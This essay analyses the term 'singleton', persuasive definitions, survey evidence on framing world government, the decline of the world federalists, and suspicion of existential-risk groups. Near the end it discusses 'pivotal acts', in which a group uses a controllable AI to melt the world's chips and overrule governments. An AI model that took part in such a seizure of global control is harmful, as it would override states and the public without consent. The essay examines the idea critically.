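The breadth of the word creates another problem. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argues that any future that prevents slavery must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers, and almost everyone would agree. He then carefully concludes that a satisfactory future needs certain stable global properties, "if not a singleton".

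A less careful speaker could use the word for any world that has such properties. The speaker could first get listeners to agree that slavery must be impossible everywhere, then ask them to support one organisation's plan to build a machine with power over everybody. If a listener objected to the machine, the speaker could go back to talking about slavery.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose lord wants to occupy the pleasant land of the bailey but retreats to the motte, a fortified mound, when attacked. The best response is to ask which kind of singleton the speaker means, and to repeat the question if the answer changes.

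Opponents can do this in reverse, by showing that a world dictatorship would be dreadful and then claiming to have refuted the case for every kind of singleton.

### Persuasive definitions and the effects of words

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson studied how definitions can change people's attitudes. He published his essay "Persuasive Definitions" in the journal *Mind* in 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Stevenson separated what a word describes from the feelings it carries. In a persuasive definition, the speaker changes what the word describes but keeps the feelings, so they attach to something new.

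*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from the French research laboratory ICAR, retells Stevenson's main example. Two people are discussing a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education, conversation and literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and concludes that he has a far deeper culture than many people. If the first speaker accepts this, the admiration that used to go with being well read now goes with being original. Stevenson also described the opposite move, in which a word still applies to the same people or things but the feelings attached to it change, as when someone uses "blackguard" as a compliment.

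When Bostrom chose "singleton", he left the meaning and emotional associations of "world government" alone and took a word from mathematics that had almost no such associations. But other people can still give the new word a persuasive definition. A supporter who defines a singleton as "humanity finally acting together" uses people's warm feelings about cooperation to promote an authority that could crush dissent. An opponent who defines it as a global dictatorship uses fear in the same way. McCluskey's "noncoercive world government" is fairer than either, because a listener can notice the tension between "noncoercive" and "world government".

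Words also affect people in ways unrelated to their definitions. Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language, discusses these "lexical effects" in *Fixing Language* (2018). For example, companies spend a lot of money choosing brand names, though a name doesn't change the product and barely describes it.

The word "singleton" probably influences readers in ways that don't depend on its definition. It sounds like a technical term, so a proposal that uses it can sound like a finding, whereas "world government" sounds like something to vote for or against. Even a person who knows both definitions well may therefore feel calmer about a singleton than about a world authority that nobody can resist. Defining the terms at the start, the usual remedy for confusing language, may not prevent this because it only clarifies what a word means.

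### How the word drifted back

People who adopt the word "singleton" often end up using it to mean a world government. The first paragraph of the LessWrong post *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* refers to "a single world government (a singleton)". *Singleton* sets a standard for an acceptable "singleton regime" by comparing it with today's developed democracies, which is hard to do if the singleton is a moral code.

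One commenter objected that Bostrom's concept is much broader than world government. Another said that "singleton" seemed to be a new term, but that the idea of world government has a long history in Western political thought, and recommended a book on it by Derek Heater.

The second comment points to a drawback of new vocabulary. Dante, Saint-Pierre, Rousseau and Kant all wrote about a single authority over many states without using the word "singleton". A newcomer who searches for that word will find Bostrom and a lot about AI, and may reinvent an objection that Rousseau made in 1756.

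The drift is easy to understand, because the post's plan relies on historical cases, which exist for governments but not for invisible machines. But once the subject is a government and the evidence is a government's record, "world government" is a better term than "singleton". The post's conclusions would then apply only to governments, and a reader who remembered Bostrom's definition might take them to cover much more.

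### New associations

The word has also picked up associations that it did not have in 1998. In the version of LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* last updated in September 2020, the first example is an artificial general intelligence that has gone through an "intelligence explosion", meaning a rapid series of self-improvements. The second is a world government "armed with mind control and social surveillance technologies". According to the entry, a singleton may obliterate civilization when it comes to power.

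All of this fits Bostrom's definition, but a democratic world republic, the first example in his 2006 paper, is missing. Another version of the entry on LessWrong lists the republic first and states that the concept is more general than an intelligence explosion started by an AI. Although the two versions define a singleton in nearly the same way, a newcomer would associate the term with either parliaments or killer machines, depending on which version they read.

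The editors did pay attention to wording. The entry's history on LessWrong records an edit that "lowered anthropomorphic connotations". They also argued over whether the groups inside a singleton would function within strict "parameters" or "perimeters", and settled on "limits".

Journalists make similar connections. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024), an opinion column, gives two examples of a singleton, a world government and an AI that has taken over the planet, but adds that a singleton could be good or bad, authoritarian or democratic. Huxley's *What is singlton*, an article in an online magazine, asks in its title whether a global dictatorship is inevitable. It presents the singleton through familiar images, including the "New World Order", a favourite phrase of conspiracy theorists. Two articles cannot show how most people understand the word, but Huxley's explains it to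 the public through the associations that a neutral term is meant to avoid.

Among people who work on AI, the shift has probably gone further. Some papers define a singleton as one dominant machine, and people in online discussions write about "aligning" the singleton (giving it the right goals). To this audience, the word may now be more alarming than "world government". A speaker who means a federation of democracies would do better to say "federation of democracies" than "singleton".

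Linguists have come to expect that a polite word that replaces an uncomfortable one will soon become uncomfortable too, because it refers to the same thing. Steven Pinker calls this the "euphemism treadmill". "Toilet", which once meant a dressing table, is one example. If many people ever argue about whether one agency should rule the world, they will attach their hopes and fears to whatever word they use for it. "Singleton" would then lose most of its neutrality but would still be useful for claims that apply to governments, machines and moral codes alike.

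## How the wording of a goal gains and loses supporters

Framing, the choice of words and emphasis used to present a proposal, can change people's answers even when the proposal stays much the same. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

Framing also affects institutional credibility, which is how readily outsiders believe an organisation's claims and trust its intentions. Unlike a poll respondent, who answers once and forgets the question, an official who feels misled by an organisation in March may not open its report on pandemics in September. The phrase that wins the most support today can therefore damage the organisation's credibility later.

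### Four ways a phrase changes who joins

Most people who hear a proposal for a world authority will never read the details, so they use its wording to guess which camp the speaker belongs to, as listeners do with "death tax". Academics are careful about wording too. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, the political scientists Ghassim and Pauli (2024) observe that many scholars explicitly distance themselves from world government, and that some of them go on to propose something very like it under a new label. They give "cosmopolitan democracy" as an example in *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

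A phrase can also drive away people who already agree with the speaker. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* describes how the Junior Chamber of Commerce in Hagerstown, Maryland, agreed in the early 1950s to co-sponsor a play about world government, then withdrew under pressure from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. The chamber's members may have liked the play as much as before, but they had to consider their standing in the town. Such departures can lead to more, because each moderate who leaves makes the remaining supporters look more extreme.

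The same words may also attract people the organisation does not want, such as those who enjoy domination for its own sake and would like to run an authority that nobody can resist. The evidence for this is thin. Yoder's history of the American campaign for world government describes many allies who left but mentions no would-be dictators who joined. Still, a few such recruits could do a lot of damage in a small organisation, especially if they ended up running it.

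Finally, an organisation may use one phrase in private and a milder one in public. Simplifying for a general audience is acceptable unless the public phrase hides something that listeners would object to. If a leaked memo shows that "better global coordination" meant "a single agency able to defeat any army", people will search everything else the organisation has published, including the honest parts, for hidden meanings.

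### A simple model

These effects pull in different directions, and a rough calculation can show how they combine. For each group in the audience, multiply the size of the group, the worth of one supporter from it, and the share of the group that supports the proposal under a given wording. Then add up the results and subtract the expected cost of seeming deceptive:

V = Σ (size × worth × rate of support) − pL

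Here p is the chance that people come to think the wording is deceptive, and L is the loss if they do. As an invented example, suppose L is 200 and the audience is 100 officials worth 5 points each, 1,000 citizens worth 1 point each, and 50 would-be authoritarians worth −10 points each because their support does harm.

| Wording | Officials | Citizens | Would-be authoritarians | Seeming deceptive | Total |
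|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "World government" | 2%: +10 | 10%: +100 | 40%: −200 | 0%: 0 | −90 |
| "Singleton" | 6%: +30 | 5%: +50 | 10%: −50 | 20%: −40 | −10 |
| "An inspected treaty on one technology" | 20%: +100 | 30%: +300 | 5%: −25 | 5%: −10 | +365 |

"World government" scores badly here only because it attracts 20 authoritarians. Without authoritarians, it would score 110 and "singleton" would score 40, so anyone who doubts that "world government" attracts them should prefer that plainer term.

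"Singleton" has a net score of zero if the chance of seeming deceptive falls to 15 per cent, because the expected loss is then 0.15 × 200 = 30 points, which equals the three groups' combined contribution. An organisation might reduce the chance to that level by printing Bostrom's list of a singleton's powers next to the word.

The treaty scores far better than either, but it differs in substance as well as in name. States that accept inspections of one technology keep their armies, their taxes and their independence in everything else. The score of 365 points is fair for an organisation that wants only the treaty. An organisation that proposes the treaty but really wants a singleton is hiding its aim, and its chance of seeming deceptive is much higher than 5 per cent.

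The model overstates the second organisation's score. Because L is fixed, the organisation would still score 375 − 200 = 175 even if discovery were certain. In practice, many of the people it had won over with talk of a treaty would leave. If discovery removed all 375 points and subtracted another 200, the value would be 375(1 − p) − 200p, which is negative when p exceeds about 65 per cent. The formula also omits the moral objection that people who agreed to inspections did not agree to be ruled.

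### What people say about world government

The best evidence on real audiences comes from an experiment in which Ghassim and Pauli questioned about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. The countries, which together have 54 per cent of the world's population, were Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Survey companies recruited people online and matched each national sample to quotas for age, gender, region and, in most countries, education.

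The researchers randomly split respondents into groups that read different proposals. One group read about a world government without further details, which let people project their own hopes and fears onto it. Another read about a democratic world government, with free and fair elections or other ways for people worldwide to take part. A third read about one with the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read about one that was both democratic and limited to global issues. In 2021 the researchers added two versions that used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue. Respondents chose from six answers, ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

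| Version of world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited, with the pandemic as the example | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited, with the pandemic as the example | 72% | 74% |

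When each country counts equally, specifying a democratic body raised support by 19 points, specifying a limited one raised it by 18, and specifying both raised it by 21. Support for the combined version would have reached about 85 per cent if the two descriptions had appealed to entirely different people. Most people who could be reassured seem to have needed only one of the two. The combined version also reduced strong opposition from 19 to 9 per cent.

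The pandemic versions are not strictly comparable with the others because the researchers used them only in the ten countries they surveyed in 2021. Those countries did not include Argentina, Russia or the United States, where support for the combined version was lowest. The population-weighted column also needs care, because China and India supply about two-thirds of the weight, from samples of 1,263 and 1,034 people.

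The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. Of the Americans who answered, 70 per cent opposed a world government described without details and 55 per cent opposed the combined version. Nearly a third of the American sample gave no answer. Russia had the next lowest support, with 56 per cent in favour of the combined version. Both countries can block any amendment to the United Nations Charter, so support is weakest in two of the countries where a world government would most need it.

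These figures record first reactions. The descriptions did not mention world taxes or the fate of national armies, and opponents had no chance to reply. Ticking "somewhat support" also commits a respondent to nothing, which is one reason the 48 per cent here is so far above the 10 per cent of citizens in the invented example.

People who say they support global policies may be sincere. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes a test by Fabre and colleagues of support for a "Global Climate Scheme" that would cost the respondents' own countries money. The researchers used a list experiment, in which people report how many items on a list they support without revealing which ones, and found no sign that people had exaggerated their support to look good. But a climate scheme would require much less of people than a world government would.

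Ghassim and Pauli changed the proposal between groups and kept the name, so their results do not show what a different name would do. The nearest evidence on that comes from comparing separate surveys. For his doctoral thesis, *Who on earth wants global democracy*, Ghassim asked people about "global democracy", meaning a directly elected world parliament and government focused on transnational issues. He found majority support in both Britain and the United States, according to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *International Poll*. The institution he asked about is almost the same as the combined version that most Americans rejected. The friendlier name may explain the difference, though the samples and questions also differed.

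None of these studies tested the word "singleton". A proper test would give everybody the same description and vary only the name.

### The rise and fall of the world federalists

The United States was once less hostile to world government. In a 1946 Gallup poll, according to Yoder, 52 per cent of Americans favoured joining in abolishing national armed forces and having an international police force keep the peace, while 24 per cent opposed it. Of 65 candidates for Congress who answered a questionnaire that year, 53 approved of turning the United Nations into a world federation.

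In February 1947 five groups merged to form the United World Federalists. The full name continued "For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War", so the founders were already stressing the kind of limit that reassures people in modern surveys. In their founding statement, quoted in PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022), they endorsed the United Nations' efforts and promised to work for a world federal government with authority to "enact, interpret and enforce world law".

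The five groups together had about 18,000 members when they merged, and by 1949 the new organisation had 45,000. In a 1948 referendum, Connecticut's voters backed its position by 130,548 to 11,467. The next year, 22 senators and more than 100 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy. Many state legislatures also passed resolutions, but the counts differ. PeaceVoice gives 23, while Wofford, who helped with a draft world constitution as a student, writes that more than half did so between 1941 and 1951.

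Opponents organised in 1950. Members of patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the federalists were subversive, and the writer Joseph Kamp published a book called *We Must Abolish These United States*, which listed the members of Congress who had supported the federalists. In October 1951 the magazine of the Sons of the American Revolution (1951) printed its own list, of sponsors of "the Resolution Favoring World Government". Pointer (2019), an advocate of world federation, describes the resolutions in Congress as calls to strengthen the United Nations, with a larger goal to follow eventually. The magazine mentioned only the larger goal, which was the part that alarmed its readers.

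Legislatures began to withdraw their support. A page of Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1949* (1949), apparently from the state's resolution for world federation, praises a system of law that had kept the American states at peace "except for one tragic occasion". Two years later the legislators repealed the 1949 resolution and an earlier one from 1943, complaining in Maryland State Archives' *House Joint Resolution 4* (1951) of an attempt to "merge the sovereignty of the United States" into an international federation. The state had presented the idea first as an extension of America's success and then as the end of its independence.

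Groups that had no plan for a world government also came under suspicion. In 1952 a Senate committee approved a ban on funds for organisations that "directly or indirectly promoted one world government or world citizenship", a measure aimed at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. The Girl Scout History Project's *The Girl Scout Red Scare Part Three* (2014) recounts how a radio personality, Robert LeFevre, accused the Girl Scouts of promoting a dangerous world order in their 1953 handbook. He claimed credit when he heard that a revision was coming, although the Scouts had begun it before he complained. A change of wording can therefore look like an admission that the critics were right, even when they did not prompt it.

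Communists opposed world government, yet many Americans took the words as a sign of sympathy with Moscow. Communists dismissed the idea as a "reactionary Utopia", and Moscow radio called Cord Meyer, the federalists' first president, the "fig leaf of American imperialism". The Soviet government had a practical reason for its hostility. Under a world government, as under the Baruch plan, it would lose its veto and America's allies could outvote it. In 1948 the editor of an American magazine pointed out that they might even authorise an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

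The federalists' own behaviour shows how allies leave to avoid being associated with other supporters. When Henry Wallace, a former vice-president well to the left of most Democrats, was expected to become a trustee of a new Foundation for World Government, other groups with the same goal promptly dissociated themselves from it. Alan Cranston, Meyer's successor, insisted that the United World Federalists barred communists from membership, even though they wanted to share a government with the Soviet Union.

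Meyer joined the CIA in 1951 and later passed secret subsidies to a national student association. Yoder considers Meyer's early ideas too benevolent to be imperialistic. But his CIA work gave anyone who had believed Moscow radio a reason to think the movement had been a front from the beginning.

Between 1951 and 1956, membership fell from about 40,000 to 17,000, and annual income from over 180,000 dollars to about 65,000.

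### How much the Cold War explains

The federalists used the same name and much the same language when the collapse began as they had while they were growing, so the wording cannot explain the collapse by itself. International conditions had changed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and from 1950 American soldiers were fighting communist armies in Korea. Sharing a government with Moscow had sounded optimistic in 1946, but many people now saw it as surrender.

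A milder name would probably not have protected the federalists much. SANE, a campaign against nuclear weapons with several of the same leaders, had a far narrower goal and didn't mention world government in its name, yet it purged alleged communists in 1960.

The proposal also had weaknesses that better wording could not fix. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War, which gave little reason to hope that a new constitution could unite the world. Other critics of the federalists argued that a government needs a sense of community among its people before it can work, and that Americans and Russians shared no such community.

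Reluctance to give up sovereignty seems to have been an obstacle whether or not communists were involved. Clarence Streit's rival campaign sought to unite only the democracies of the North Atlantic, which excluded the Soviet Union. His book *Union Now* sold over 300,000 copies and the movement had support in Congress, but it produced no federation either. The same governments did sign the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, which created NATO, an alliance whose members keep their own armies and can leave.

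Wording still mattered because it gave opponents something easy to attack. In Ghassim and Pauli's experiment, everyone in the relevant groups read that the world government would be democratic or limited, but in a real campaign, most people hear about a proposal partly from its opponents, who can leave out "with limited powers" and repeat the rest.

Yoder blames the federalists for losing their nerve. In 1951 they endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not join, and by 1956 their platform included "Halting Communist Expansion". Norman Cousins, one of their presidents, later said that the organisation "was strongest when its message was purest". The dates fit his claim, but the attacks of 1950 came before the change of policy in 1951. The diluted message may have been more a result of the decline than a cause of it, and with a purer message the organisation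 might have lost members even faster during the Korean War.

Better publicity did not restore the movement. In 1961 Cousins gave $50,000, which paid for a public relations firm. The following year 3,000 people joined, but 2,000 members did not renew.

### From federalists to "global solutions"

The organisation changed its name repeatedly. By 1970 it was the World Federalists of the United States of America, and later it became the World Federalist Association. According to SourceWatch's *Citizens for Global Solutions*, it took the name Citizens for Global Solutions in 2004, when it merged with the Campaign for UN Reform. Few people would object to the idea of global solutions, but the name gave little indication of what the group proposed. The group promised to promote "closer American cooperation with and support for international institutions". Union of International Associations' *Citizens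 for Global Solutions* likewise gives its aim as support for "an enhanced, reformed United Nations".

This was a large change of emphasis, but Citizens for Global Solutions did not conceal its older goal. In a statement that Vote Smart reproduces, it said that the World Federalist Association, now operating under the new name, still had "the great goal of establishing a world federal system". A later event on the group's site, *Not an Ultimate Goal but an Immediate Necessity*, advertised its advocacy of a "Democratic World Federation". Anybody who looked could find out what the group wanted, so the softer name carried less risk than a secret aim would have. It is hard to say whether the name won any supporters, because the merger happened at the same time.

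Old wording can outlast the people who chose it. In 1949 Connecticut's legislature called for a constitutional convention to let the United States take part in a world federal government. Decades later, the state's House of Representatives voted unanimously to rescind the call, according to Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees*. The same resolution withdrew a 1958 call for a convention about income tax, so the vote may have had as much to do with constitutional conventions as with world government.

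### The word "federal" at Maastricht

Negotiators took the disputed word "federal" out of the Maastricht Treaty at a time when the Cold War was no longer the issue. The twelve members of the European Community were negotiating the treaty in 1991 to create the European Union. A draft from Luxembourg, which was chairing the talks, gave the union a federal goal, and the British government objected.

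On 18 December 1991, Prime Minister John Major told Parliament that the "misleading and controversial word 'federal'" had gone (Major, 1991, *Mr Major's Commons Statement on Maastricht*). He said the other governments had agreed to return to a phrase from the Community's founding treaty, "ever closer union among the peoples of Europe", which had "a different connotation".

The word "federal" meant different things to different people, which was part of the difficulty. Many Germans understand a federal system as one in which the regions keep important powers, while many British politicians took a federal Europe to mean a central government in Brussels. *The "federal goal" of European union* (1991), a French-language article in the federalist journal *L'Europe en formation*, contrasts the German chancellor Helmut Kohl, who could draw on his country's experience, with Major, who claimed not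 to know what "federalism" meant because he had found so many definitions in the dictionary. The article predicts that the word will disappear from the treaty, but argues that the dispute goes beyond semantics and that later negotiations will have to settle it.

Replacing a word that misleads some of its audience can make a text more honest, but the replacement, "ever closer union", was itself unclear. CVCE's *Der Vertrag über die Europäische Union* calls it a vague expression and traces it to the 1949 statute of the Council of Europe, an organisation of independent governments. In the preamble to the 1992 treaty that founded the European Union, the signatory governments added that decisions should be taken "as closely as possible to the citizen".

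A writer in The Spectator thought the deletion meant nothing, because a single economic policy would make Europe "federal in all but name". Major had also won substantive changes. Governments would still cooperate on foreign policy and fighting crime outside the Community's central institutions, and Britain could stay out of both the single currency and the common rules on employment. According to The Independent, he got a hero's welcome in the Commons, but nobody can tell how much of it was for the missing word rather than the exemptions.

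The Eurosceptics soon turned on Major over provisions that were still in the treaty, including more majority voting, more powers for the European Parliament and a common citizenship. Civitas' *Treaty of Maastricht* recounts that Danish voters rejected the treaty in June 1992 and that the British government only narrowly won a vote on it in the Commons. Removing "federal" may have made the treaty easier for governments to sign, but it did little to win over people who disliked its contents.

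The substitute phrase, "ever closer union", later became contentious too. Major had brought it back as a reassurance, but in 2016 another British prime minister, David Cameron, negotiated an exemption from it.

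## What talk of world control has done to the credibility of existential-risk organisations

Critics accuse organisations that study existential risk of wanting a world government, or of wanting to run the world themselves, though these organisations seldom campaign for a world government. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Members of the movement have argued in public about how far they brought the accusation on themselves.

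### Who "we" are

In 2023 a longtermist warned others in the movement that outsiders reasonably see them as seeking power. He thought the trouble began with the word "we" in statements such as "we should try and influence the long-term future". Longtermists mean everybody, but listeners take it to mean the longtermists, so a small group with a clever argument seems to be taking charge of something enormous that nobody thought anyone could control. It did not help that many of the people making the argument, himself included, were fairly wealthy, well-educated white men.

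He accepted a suggestion that longtermists should talk of acting "on behalf of everyone". This hardly helps, because kings have claimed the same and it is still unclear who gave longtermists the job.

Other effective altruists doubted that outsiders were misreading anything. One cited Bostrom's singleton paper as a cause for alarm and had the impression that Bostrom would like a single government to control everything important and arrange it perfectly. Another replied that Bostrom cares less about perfection than about security, since a singleton could suppress malicious individuals, arms races and the slow damage that millions of people do together. The first commenter accepted this but thought it might make the idea more dangerous, because most people would laugh at extreme measures meant to fill the galaxy with bliss but might accept them if the alternative was death.

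The reply is closer to what Bostrom wrote. His paper does not recommend creating a singleton, and it discusses the harm a bad one could do. But if a member of the movement can read it as a statement of sympathy, a hostile outsider will probably read it that way too.

One participant had read 334 answers from British teenagers applying for a fellowship, who had to give their strongest objection to one of two videos about helping the future and choosing moral priorities. He could remember hardly any that mentioned a grab for power. Many objected that it was wrong to put future people ahead of people who are suffering now. The answers are weak evidence, because applicants want to please and he had asked the latest group to stick to the videos' core arguments. But they do suggest that world control is not the first thing newcomers think of when they hear about longtermism.

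The movement's conduct probably mattered more than its pronouns, because people could understand it without having heard of a singleton. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the movement's most famous donor, spent millions of dollars supporting candidates for the United States Congress. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. One commenter thought his political spending alone justified the perception. Another mentioned Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the movement acquired for conferences.

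### Seeking power for good reasons

In 2024, a researcher at OpenAI argued more generally that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, cultivates governments and companies, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and recruits students. Every campaign does some of this, but he thought AI safety did more than most because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on a fairly uniform elite.

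He also argued that outsiders defend themselves against groups like this. Critics had attacked the influence of billionaires' money and asked whose values the machines would follow. Journalists had hinted at conspiracies, and a rival movement had formed to promote AI models that anyone can download. These critics mostly looked at who would gain power and paid little attention to the reasons offered. He thought this habit was useful, because people who want power can usually find an argument for it.

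Professing good intentions does little for a group's credibility, because dishonest groups profess them too. Suppose an outsider thinks that 10 per cent of the groups that ask for emergency powers would abuse them. If every group promises not to, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose the outsider asks each group to let other people remove its leaders, and that 90 per cent of honest groups agree but only 20 per cent of abusive ones do. Out of 100 groups, 81 honest ones and two abusive ones accept, so the chance that an accepting group would abuse its powers is 2/83, or about 2.4 per cent. The estimate falls because an abusive group has much to lose by giving outsiders a real veto, whereas it can copy improved wording without giving anything up.

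Some readers objected that the comparison with other movements rested on impressions, and that environmentalists also want to reorganise society and feel that time is short. The researcher answered that he had compared AI safety with most campaigns, not all. A commenter pointed out that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance however they behaved, because they want polluters to pay for the damage that pollution does. The same must be true of anyone who asks AI companies to slow down.

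Others found it odd that an OpenAI employee would say this, since the company hopes to build the most powerful technology in history and might benefit if its critics had less influence. He added a note about his job. The conflict of interest does not make his examples false, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

The most probing objection was that people may resent only clumsy attempts to gain power, so a movement with better manners would be safe. It used the example of Alice, an imaginary woman who wants a job in housing policy and goes to a networking event, which nobody would resent. He replied that one event means nothing, but that someone who takes every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people in the room does make others wary. He granted that an individual can often avoid this with tact, but a movement can't do so as easily, because it has to recruit politically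 skilled people, and they change its character. He thought people were mostly wrong to believe they could escape the problem by being cleverer.

His remedies would leave the movement with less power. He wanted it to inform the public, to help create safeguards against anyone gaining too much control, and to care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already agree with it. He also advised people to drop the idea that they must "ensure" a good outcome, because anyone who feels responsible for the result will try to control everybody who could spoil it.

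One reader answered that none of this would be enough. He thought things would go well only if people with a rare combination of beliefs held power, though he wanted firm limits on what they could later do with it. The two men disagree mainly about the danger. A public backlash is worth accepting if only a few people can prevent a catastrophe, but it is needless damage if ordinary competent officials can do so. Most outsiders do not believe that only a few people can save them, so accepting a backlash for that reason looks arrogant to them.

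### Pivotal acts

Suspicion is strongest where the plan itself involves overruling everyone else. One such plan is a pivotal act, a decisive intervention by a single group that prevents a later catastrophe. The idea is associated with Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In the usual illustration, a group builds an AI that it can control and uses it to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips companies use to train AI systems, so that nobody can build a more dangerous AI.

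Readers of the 2024 argument disagreed about what MIRI's old plan amounted to. One described it as obtaining a godlike AI and taking over the world. A second called that grossly inaccurate, because the AI would be only just powerful enough to stop the others. A third said that destroying other people's computers starts out as terrorism by ordinary standards, and that the government would try to seize the AI, so the group would have to defy the government as well.

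A fourth reader thought it mattered who was supposed to act, because somebody who urges the American government to stop dangerous AI projects gains almost no power by doing so. MIRI's defenders said that it had long ago stopped planning to use such an AI itself and now discussed what anyone who had one should do. They considered its early statements as irrelevant as a president's school essays. Critics suspected that MIRI would still have used such an AI if it had built one first.

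A pivotal act, such as melting existing chips, would not by itself create a singleton. But factories can make new chips, so the group that melted the old ones would have to watch those factories for years. To do so against the wishes of every army on Earth, it would need something very close to the supremacy in Bostrom's definition. The phrase "pivotal act" makes this hard to see because "act" suggests something brief.

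The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that an AI company does harm by planning to force all the others to close, however gently, even if it never carries out the plan. The others will have a reason to distrust the company and will be less willing to work with it on safety. Its own employees may also wonder how its leaders would treat them in a disagreement. Critch wanted many institutions to share the work of controlling dangerous AI.

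The group needs trust because it cannot act alone. It has to buy chips and electricity from the people it means to overrule, and a state that learned of the plan would have every reason to attempt the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Anyone with a low opinion of those institutions will object that trust matters little if a careless competitor builds a fatal system next year, but Critch's argument is stronger unless the group can keep its plan secret. That would be hard, because people have been discussing pivotal acts on public websites for years.

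### A milder definition of longtermism

Longtermists have also considered how to word their central belief. In 2019, MacAskill discussed whether "longtermism" should mean the strong claim that an action's effects on the very distant future matter most, or the mild claim that the long-term future deserves special concern. He used the term for the mild claim, partly because it would appeal to more people, and the strong claim became known as "strong longtermism". In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he accordingly calls the long-term future "a key moral priority", where a strong longtermist would have written "the".

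Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement who now fiercely criticises it, attacked longtermism in Salon in 2022 and treated this concern with appeal as marketing.

MacAskill wanted the word to attract people, but he explained his choice in public. Other philosophers defend the strong version under its own name, so anyone can find both his explanation and their arguments. Broad movements usually take their names from what most of their supporters believe, and a person can be an environmentalist, for example, without ranking forests above everything else.

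The charge would be fairer against an organisation that recruited people with the mild claim but spent their money according to the strong one. For example, a donor might give because she agrees that future people matter, then learn that the organisation has stopped buying malaria nets because it considers every present disease trivial compared with the next million years. She would have good reason to feel deceived, even though every sentence in the appeal was true.

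### The "freedom tag"

In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom vividly described the most alarming policy, under which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. He called the device a "freedom tag" and headed the passage "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. The names seem to be a dark joke about how governments sell such measures.

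Specialists such as Hanson and Nielsen disputed Bostrom's reasoning. Torres and other critics of longtermism focused on the surveillance, and presented the paper as evidence that leading longtermists would seriously consider watching everybody on Earth. That is true, but it leaves out the conditions Bostrom attached to the policy, which readers remember much less easily than the surveillance tag.

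A duller phrase, such as "enhanced monitoring capacity", would have attracted less criticism but told readers less about what the policy involves. Bostrom would deserve more blame if somebody later worked out what the phrase meant. His wording probably damaged his field's reputation among people who heard about the idea second-hand, but he hid nothing from people who read the paper.

### Thiel's Antichrist lectures

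The best-known attack on talk of world control comes from Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes him suggesting at Oxford in 2023 that people should perhaps fear a "one-world totalitarian state" more than Armageddon. By 2025 he had developed this idea into four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition comes to power before the end of the world.

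Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) sets out the argument from recordings. Thiel said that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He argued that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Frightened people will then accept a world government, through which the Antichrist will rule them. In the second lecture Thiel, who had once donated to Yudkowsky's institute, named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Gizmodo reports that in the first lecture he said the Antichrist would be someone "like Greta or Eliezer".

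Thiel's description of Bostrom is wrong on the main point, because Bostrom wants to slow only the dangerous technologies. But Bostrom has offered reasons for stronger global governance, so Thiel did not invent the connection. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the most advanced AI research everywhere, which is drastic but does not extend to all science.

Thiel's theology raises a problem that supporters of a singleton also face, because a power strong enough to prevent a catastrophe is also strong enough to cause one. Thiel hopes for a "katechon", St Paul's word for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and his candidate is the United States. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him conceding that anything too weak to become the Antichrist probably isn't much good as a katechon. He therefore sees America as the likeliest base both for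 a one-world state and for resistance to it. According to Reason, Thiel refused to offer a systematic formula for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think for themselves.

Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist were private, but leaked audio made them a national story through the Washington Post in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Thiel later co-wrote two essays on the subject for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 he took the lectures to Paris, where, according to Fortune (2026), he presented a choice between a "one-world state" and collapse. He then gave them in Rome, where Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*).

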